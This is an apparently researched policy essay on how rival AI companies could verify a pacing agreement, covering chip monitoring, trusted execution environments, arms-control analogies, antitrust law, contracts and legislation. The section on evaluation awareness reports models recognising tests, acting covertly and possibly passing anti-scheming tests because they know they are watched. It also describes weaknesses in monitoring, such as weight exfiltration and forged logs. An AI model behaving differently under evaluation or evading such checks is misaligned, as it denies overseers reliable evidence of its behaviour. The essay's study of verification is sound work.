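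The device designed by Cankaya and colleagues is the closest AI equivalent to the guarded gates at the Votkinsk missile factory. A 100-gigabit link, which they call typical for the edge of a data centre, could carry a two-terabyte model out in less than three minutes. The device would make that hard to do unnoticed. It would not stop a secret run inside the building, and a model that helped with research there might never send anything suspicious over the link. The design also assumes that someone guards the building against hidden connections, and it doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

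### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

Safety testing before release protects customers only if they get the model that the testers examined. Testers can record the hash of the weights they tested, but they also need to know which weights the company's machines load afterwards. The company's own software could report the correct hash while the machines run a different model.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, could provide the evidence. It runs approved code and signs a statement of what it ran, using a key that the chip's owner can't read. In its March 2026 *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests using one to confirm that the code and weights are the same in testing as in deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But *Verifying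 International Agreements on AI*, which describes the pilot, says current versions are probably hackable. Ansari adds that the versions on AI chips did not yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier model requires.

Alternatively, a checker could pick customer requests at random from the company's logs and rerun them on trusted machines with the tested weights. Cankaya argues that the exact numbers a model produces act as a fingerprint of its weights, software and hardware. A different model would usually give different numbers even if it produced the same words. The checker could compare the log with hashes of the traffic taken at the time, to keep the company from inventing the log afterwards.

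If the log is complete, the same check could help date the first internal use of a new model. The checker would look for the earliest logged request whose answer matches the new weights.

Hashes can also be too strict. Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash although the model behaves almost the same. They also update models after release and change the filters around them, and a filter change can affect safety without changing the weights. An agreement would have to specify which changes require new tests. For compression, the company could also commit to the conversion program, and the checker could repeat the conversion.

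### What warhead inspection can teach

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar conflict between evidence and secrecy. Radiation measurements can show that an object is a warhead, but detailed ones can also reveal its design.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF treaty could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 with a simple neutron measurement. The two missiles looked identical from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads.

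Physicists have developed information barriers to confirm that an object is a real warhead. An information barrier is a sealed instrument that takes a detailed measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a green or red light. British and Norwegian scientists built one together. The host may fear that the instrument secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to make several identical instruments and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart.

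The trusted facility for rerunning AI work serves the same purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the checker supplies and secures the machines, while the company controls what leaves the building. The company could block radio signals, search the operators for storage devices and read the testing program beforehand. It would also need to limit the number of questions, because the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities.

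A radiation detector measures the object in front of it, and plutonium's radiation is hard to imitate without plutonium. The trusted facility instead receives files that the AI company has chosen, so the company can supply a genuine file that has nothing to do with the forbidden work. AI is easier to verify in one respect, because a checker can repeat a computation and identify a file exactly.

Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, argue that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no similar check can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. Their argument seems right for promises about safety, but it is too pessimistic for limits on compute, since chips, power and operations can all be measured.

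### How ready the methods are

Baker and four co-authors published *Verifying International Agreements on AI* in 2025, after interviewing 18 experts. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that record data travelling between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
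- national intelligence.

The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. According to the paper, the three technical layers will probably be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

Each technical layer has a different obstacle. Features inside the chip could give the most precise evidence, but a security flaw in them might require replacing millions of chips. At $30,000 each, 4 million chips would cost $120 billion. The strongest recording devices would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. Sensors can be added to existing chips, but they leave a margin of error. They are therefore better suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work than to a ceiling on the largest training run.

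Ansari's April 2026 review similarly classes physical inspection as deployable now, but proof of training and secure on-chip operation counters as still needing research and development. The counters could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so a pacing agreement signed in 2027 would have to start without them.

MIRI's *Summary* of a technical report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, first published in November 2024, concludes that inspectors could almost immediately start counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras. Logging and rerunning workloads could give strong evidence that no forbidden training took place, but indirect measurements are hard to protect against deliberate cheating. A 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters", which would record fingerprints of all the traffic entering and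 leaving a group of chips. Cankaya and colleagues built on that idea, and by mid-2026 they had a detailed design but no device. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

These reviews mostly consider agreements between states, whose agencies might take chips apart or tamper with the supply chain. Ansari expects a commercial company to rely mainly on software attacks, which existing security techniques can in principle address. MIRI's *Summary* also says some of the tools would be excessive for domestic use, because companies tend to be less willing to break the law. AI companies might therefore be able to use equipment that would be too weak for an agreement between the United States and China, as long as breaking their own agreement had legal consequences.

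Ansari finds that when an industry regulates itself, verification methods that require changes to hardware or coordination between firms are effectively unavailable. The remaining methods are cloud providers' records, control over access to cloud computing, signed reports from trusted execution environments and internal licensing rules. Ansari may underestimate what companies will accept, since Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted outside evaluators voluntarily, although that is a smaller step than letting an engineer chosen by a competitor attach a device to every server.

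Larger trials have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network recording devices with reruns on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running another pilot on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the checks in that pilot and will publish failures as well as successes. Amodo, which has a commercial interest because it builds such equipment, gives no results for either pilot. A rack is a much larger test than a single chip, but still far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

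### Whether people can fill the gap

Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators, which implies that companies needn't wait for new hardware. The technical researchers also recommend using people early, but they don't expect people alone to provide reliable verification.

The best argument for relying on people is that frontier AI development involves so many of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A large secret project might need engineers, data-centre technicians and accountants, any of whom could report it. Unlike a power sensor, people can also follow up an odd remark or ask why a project exists.

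Inspectors might still miss a violation confined to a small team. Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level, which includes short-notice inspections and hardware checks, is meant to detect active deception, but Brundage and colleagues say this level is not yet feasible.

Human inspectors can replace technology for some checks but not others. They can count servers, search a building and ask staff when they began using a model. But an inspector with a company login sees only what the company's software displays, and can't tell by looking at a server whether its log is complete. To verify a pause covering a million chips, the inspector needs records that the company can't alter. Technical monitoring also requires people to guard the sensors and decide whether an experiment counts as safety research.

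Human inspectors also remember what they learn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a suggestion by Harack and colleagues that volunteer auditors could work in physical isolation. It also suggests using AI auditors, whose memory the company could wipe afterwards, although in 2025 it was unclear when they would be reliable enough. Rival AI companies would also need to find an auditor that neither had built.

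### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a missile, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It could make a safety test misleading even if the company gave the testers the right model and hid nothing.

Some models openly mention that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since superseded, voiced awareness of being tested in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often said it was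 being tested.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, is also difficult to measure. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They found that which model produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores and could change which model ranked highest. A way of asking the question that worked well for one model could do little better than guessing for another. Two companies that agreed to a limit on evaluation awareness could easily get different results from tests that looked equivalent.

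Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing statements of test awareness in the reasoning of openly available models had at most a small effect on their answers. It also cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which similar changes altered how often models acted covertly. The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour.

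Training can make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

A pacing agreement can still require a company to run certain tests on a certain model. A checker can verify that the company ran them, but can be less sure from a pass that the model will behave safely in use. Evaluators could compare the test results with a random sample of the model's logged work, including work inside the company, though they would need to protect customers' privacy. Limits on training compute avoid the problem of predicting behavior from tests, because the number of operations in a training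 run doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves.

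## What private companies lack that states have

Treaty inspectors can enter a missile base or a chemical plant because a government has agreed to admit them and has the power to grant them access. AI companies can agree to admit inspectors too, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, but each company controls only its own premises and records. Competition law also restricts what rivals may promise one another.

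A state brings four powers to an arms-control agreement. It can admit foreign inspectors to any site on its territory, whoever owns it. It can compel private firms to file declarations and answer questions. Its intelligence services can search for undeclared sites by methods that would be criminal for a company. If the other side cheats, the state can retaliate with anything from trade sanctions to building up its own weapons.

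The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on all four. It would ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and member states could use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out. AI companies could impose this limit only on themselves, whereas the treaty would also bind many universities and small firms that had never signed anything, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

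### How a treaty opens a private plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, so it gives an international inspector no direct right to inspect a privately owned pesticide factory in Texas. Congress supplied that right in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The US government first asks the owner or operator for consent, which they may refuse for any reason. If they refuse, the government asks a judge to authorize the inspection.

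For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. It has to show that the treaty subjects that kind of plant to inspection, but it doesn't have to suspect the owner of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of the place. Once a judge has issued the warrant, anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspectors breaks the law and faces civil penalties.

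The Act also protects the owner. A company can sue the US government for harm caused by international inspectors, who themselves have immunity. The president may also refuse an inspection that threatens national security. These safeguards could put the United States in breach of the treaty, since a judge might find too little evidence for a challenge inspection that the treaty obliges the country to accept. No state has demanded a challenge inspection, so the conflict remains theoretical.

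Company A can consent to audits in advance by signing a contract with company B. But if A's guards later turn the auditor away, B can only enforce the contract. It can't ask a judge for a search warrant, and an auditor who goes in anyway is trespassing.

### What a contract can do about a breakout

Suppose companies A and B have agreed on a ceiling for training runs, and A secretly begins a run that exceeds it. B has a right to audit A's records, but on day 10 A refuses to let the auditor in. Ordinary litigation could take years, so the contract would need a faster procedure. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration rules, an emergency arbitrator should decide within 15 days of receiving the file. If the appointment takes two days, the order arrives on day 27. That leaves 15 days of a six-week window if A obeys. If it doesn't, B still has to go to court.

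The contract could avoid some of this delay by treating a refusal as a violation. If A kept the auditor out for more than 48 hours, B could resume its training immediately, without having to prove what A was doing. A would then have little to gain from stalling. But B might use a trivial dispute about access as an excuse to leave, so an arbitrator would have to review B's claim afterwards.

A shared auditor would help B learn of a violation sooner. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a version of this. One auditor would test several companies' models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause, and the auditor would notify the other companies, which would pause work on similar models. Each company's contract with the auditor would specify the right to send and receive these notices. METR's current agreements give Anthropic and OpenAI no such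 right regarding each other. The same clause could cover violations of a training ceiling, though the auditor would first have to detect them.

Contracts can also make cheating expensive. Under the deterrence formula given earlier, the loss from getting caught must exceed G(1 − p)/p, where G is the gain from cheating successfully and p is the chance of detection. For a breakout worth $20 billion, A must stand to lose at least $2.2 billion if the auditor would catch it 90 per cent of the time, $13.3 billion at 60 per cent, and $60 billion at 25 per cent.

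B could sue A for damages of that size, but it would have to prove how much it lost because A's model came out early, which could take years. The companies could agree on the sum beforehand, but American courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss rather than a penalty. If B loses roughly what A gains, $13.3 billion looks defensible, but $60 billion looks like a penalty. Weak detection therefore requires a sum that a court is likely to refuse to enforce.

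Escrow solves the problem of collecting the money. Each company would deposit a large sum with a bank, which would pay it to the other parties when the auditor reported a violation. A would lose the money within days and could argue about it later. The deposit still has to be big enough, because with $1 billion in escrow and no other penalty, deterring a breakout worth $20 billion requires a 95 per cent chance of detection. The threat of losing money also deters only a company that expects to need it. If A believes that a few months' lead will decide the race, it may accept losing the deposit in order to win.

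Treaties usually require notice before a party leaves. The ABM Treaty required six months and New START three. A contract could do the same, and a judge could order a company to keep its promise until the notice ran out. This would protect the other company from an open departure but not a secret one, because a company planning a breakout won't give notice.

### Everyone the contract leaves out

A contract between AI companies binds only the companies that sign it, but third parties hold much of the evidence needed to verify compliance. If company A rents its chips, company B's auditor has no right to enter the cloud provider's building or to see how many chips A uses there.

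A and B could pass the obligation on by promising to rent only from providers that let the auditor check the rental records. Large customers can insist on such terms. European banks already do, because an EU regulation on digital resilience requires their contracts for critical computing services to include rights of access and audit. But A and B would have no regulator supporting their demand, and a cloud provider that also builds its own models might decline to give a competitor's auditor access.

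Companies that never signed are a harder problem. If A and B slow down and a third company doesn't, the contract gives them no claim against it. They could agree that the limits lapse once an outsider gets within, say, three months of the frontier, but then the outsider could end the agreement by catching up. If several companies jointly refused to do business with the outsider, or with a member that cheated, they might be organising an illegal boycott, though each could still lawfully resume its own training.

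Governments can override a contract. A defence ministry might order work that has to run on computers no outside auditor may see, or a new law might forbid something the agreement requires. The companies can provide for these cases in the agreement, but they can't refuse to obey the law because a competitor would object.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Even the remedies between A and B depend on the contract being lawful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court won't order a company to carry out an illegal restraint, so A might break the agreement and then argue that it was void from the start.

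Courts condemn some agreements between competitors automatically, or "per se", including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight considers the choice between these two approaches decisive, and thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a bare restriction on output.

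The worst precedent for AI companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that defends a joint pause by saying that the race is too dangerous is making much the same argument as the engineers.

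David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, counters that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He also thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under that doctrine, a restriction gets the more lenient test if it is a necessary part of a wider legitimate project. A joint testing programme that requires each company to hold a model back until the tests are finished has a better chance under it than a bare promise to train less. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, similarly thinks the companies made their position harder to defend by stressing the slowdown instead of shared safety protocols.

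The risk depends on what the companies exchange as well as on what they promise. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing technical facts about threats, weaknesses and incidents as safer, and discussing capabilities, release dates, investment in training and the pace of innovation as closer to illegal. Applying this distinction to the six test provisions gives roughly the following result.

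| Provision | What rivals would have to share or agree | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the largest training run | A limit on an essential input, and the size of current runs | High |
| Ceiling on the share of compute for capabilities research | A limit on research, and how each company divides its compute | High |
| Delay before internal use | A minimum waiting time, and the dates of unreleased models | High |
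| Safety testing before release | Test methods and results | Lower, if each company sets its own release date |
| Pause in a named kind of training | An agreement to stop | High |
| Prompt reporting of incidents | Technical facts about what went wrong | Low |

The four provisions that would slow development all carry a high risk. The two safer ones would make development more careful but would not limit how fast each company proceeds.

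Customers, as well as the Justice Department, could challenge an agreement between AI companies to slow down. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and thereby reduced the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying customers nationwide, don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

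The case looks weak on its published facts. It relies mainly on an essay, several public replies to it, and the statement employees signed in July. Publicly agreeing with an opinion isn't the same as committing to act on it. A signed contract with a ceiling and an auditor would leave much less room for that defence. A private plaintiff who wins under the Sherman Act also recovers three times the actual damage.

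European law raises a similar problem. The EU's main competition rule mentions agreements that limit "technical development", although it allows exceptions for those that benefit consumers. Clubic cites a case in which the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean emissions any better than the law required. Their earlier work together on cleaner exhaust systems was legal.

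### What an independent intermediary can fix

Much of the danger in exchanging information comes from each company learning its competitors' plans. If company A knows that company B won't train a large model before March, A is under less pressure to compete. An intermediary can collect the same information without passing it on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, though few details are public, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The Forum's members at that time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

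The traditional protection is to publish only averages. Under health care guidance that other industries also followed, American agencies used to treat a survey of competitors as safe if a third party ran it, the price and cost data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023.

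A pacing agreement could hardly work within those limits. Three months is twice as long as a six-week response window. There are only about five leading companies, and one of them could easily own more than a quarter of their combined compute. An average also doesn't show which company broke the agreement. If five companies promise to use no more than 20 per cent of their compute on capabilities research and the average comes out at 24, one company may have used 40 per cent while the other four stayed at 20, or all five may have gone slightly over.

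The common inspectorate suggested earlier, which would share only its verdicts, would work better than averages. Recent cases on pricing software give this design some support. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two federal appeals decisions that depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. The claims failed where the software processed each client's data separately, as an auditor would when comparing each company with a fixed ceiling. But those cases were about prices, and the companies had not openly agreed on a limit.

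The agreed limit remains the main problem. An intermediary can stop the companies from learning one another's secrets, but a court could still decide that the 20 per cent ceiling is itself an illegal restraint.

### What enforcers have said, and what government could change

In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies disagree about whether they need one. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver, and Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

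Federal enforcers have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but open to questions about specific projects. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team monitored collaboration between AI companies and was open to "creative solutions". On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. He suspected them of seeking barriers against new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern could have a meeting. According to Mondaq, the Justice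 Department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Most outside experts seem to want something similar. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel in November. Almost none of the panellists wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law was adequate but guidance would help. One panellist recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

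The forms of government help differ in how much they protect:

- **Guidance** explains what the agencies are likely to challenge. They issued a statement in 2014 that made it easier for companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar one for AI would help with incident reports, but the 2014 statement did not cover limits on output or release dates.
- **A business review letter** tells companies whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Like guidance, it may persuade a court, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.
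- **Registration** under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees a joint research venture the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. Holland & Knight consider this only partial protection for a pacing agreement.
- **A government-sponsored agreement** under the Defense Production Act gives companies that follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Whether a slowdown in AI would qualify is untested.
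- **Legislation** could exempt pacing agreements or simply impose the limit. In the second case the companies would be obeying a rule, with no need for an agreement that anyone could challenge.

The president has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so he is unlikely to sponsor an agreement. Guidance is more realistic, but it would mainly cover promises that were already fairly safe.

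### Reactor operators that inspect one another

American nuclear operators provide the best evidence that private companies can build a serious inspectorate. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they realised that one badly run reactor could destroy public support for all the others. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

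INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes staff from other operators, watches the crews at work, reads the records and interviews people. INPO gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5, and the operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, attributes much of its success to this peer pressure.

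Operators also face financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes operators help pay for accidents at one another's plants. If damage to the public exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every operator can owe more than $150 million for each reactor it runs.

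INPO relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor down. Without that threat, INPO had trouble getting a plant's owner to change. It spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior management was at fault, and early in 1988 the chairman and the president both left.

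AI companies have some of the same reasons to cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face damaged the whole industry's reputation, and a worse one could bring severe regulation for every company. The companies could also copy the insurance arrangement by forming a mutual insurer that refuses cover to any company that turns inspectors away. That would be worth trying even without a law, though it would deter only companies that needed the cover.

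The comparison fails mainly because the nuclear operators weren't racing each other. In 1979 most were regional monopolies whose regulators set their prices. A utility in Georgia could teach one in Illinois how to run a pump more safely without losing a customer. Many reactors have since had to sell power in competitive markets, and INPO has survived, so this kind of cooperation can evidently withstand some competition. But running a reactor well for six months doesn't give its owner the means to build a better one, and the owner couldn't win the whole market by building it first.

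INPO also asks its members to run their plants safely, which is easier than restraint because safe plants break down less often and sell more electricity. Following the inspectors' advice therefore usually pays over time, and none of the members ever agreed to generate less power.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reportedly been planning their own standards body. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Altman told employees that the body would have to start without relying on the US government to lead. It would then resemble INPO, the US nuclear industry's standards body, but without a government regulator alongside it.

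### Laws that could fill the gap

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress supply the missing authority. He had already called in June for mandatory outside testing and an agency able to block dangerous models, on the pattern of aircraft certification, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. His November essay sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News summarises in the most detail:

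1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they authorise, test models and audit companies. The authorities can block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Companies admit independent evaluators with employee-like access.
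4. A much more capable model has to wait about 60 to 90 days before the company uses it to improve its successors. The authorities can extend the wait.
5. Models above a given level of capability must meet matching safety and security standards. If they don't, the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states could go beyond in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he prefers law to voluntary commitments because he thinks the public is at risk if even one company abandons its commitments.

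A law of this kind would solve several problems with contracts. It would bind companies that never wanted an agreement, let the authorities block a training run in progress, and protect the waiting period from being challenged as a private cartel. It would turn three of the test provisions into legal duties: safety testing, incident reporting and the delay before internal use, at least where the new model works on its successors. The fifth principle could lead to a pause in training, but only if a model failed to meet the standards. None of the five principles limits the size of a training run or the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, so rivals who wanted those limits would still need an agreement.

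Competitors would also have to trust the regulator. B could be confident that A was obeying the law only if the agency had enough skilled staff and was willing to block an important company's product. thezvi supports the principles but doubts whether the tests and audits would be effectively enforced. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks slowing down is not enough and has proposed, with Senator Bernie Sanders, a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Congress has not passed either plan.

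Some governments already have part of the authority. Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legally required audit is more dependable than a voluntary evaluation because the company can't cancel it. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows a safety law won't necessarily check a promise it made to a competitor. The wait until 2028 is also long for companies that measure their leads over competitors in weeks.

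The European Union's powers are broader. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations, the level above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand technical documents, which must include the computing resources used in training. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

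The Commission could therefore ask for the figure that matters most under a ceiling on training runs, but it would have to keep the answer confidential, so a rival would not see it. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that stays inside an American laboratory. A pacing agreement most needs to cover these unreleased models.

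### Whether companies should police themselves

Many critics object to companies checking one another at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to Amodei's comparison of AI evaluators to bank supervisors by pointing out that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. Without that backing, he expects AI evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that those who are paid as well as the staff will depend on its money.

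Amodei partly agrees with the critics, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The Peach Bottom case also supports their argument, because even a respected private inspectorate needed a regulator to make a stubborn company listen.

But Enron is an imperfect comparison for an agreement between rivals. Arthur Andersen's client wanted a lenient auditor, and nobody with a strong interest in a strict one had any say in the choice. If OpenAI slows down on the condition that Anthropic does too, OpenAI wants the people inspecting Anthropic to be as strict as possible. Rivals that can choose or veto each other's inspectors have an incentive to catch cheating.

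Private companies have much less incentive than states to set strict limits. They might all be content with a limit too high to constrain any of them, and an impressive inspectorate to confirm that they had complied. The European carmakers kept to their agreement, but the people who breathed the exhaust had no part in it. Someone accountable to the public has to decide whether an agreement is worth verifying, even though competitors may be able to do the verification themselves.
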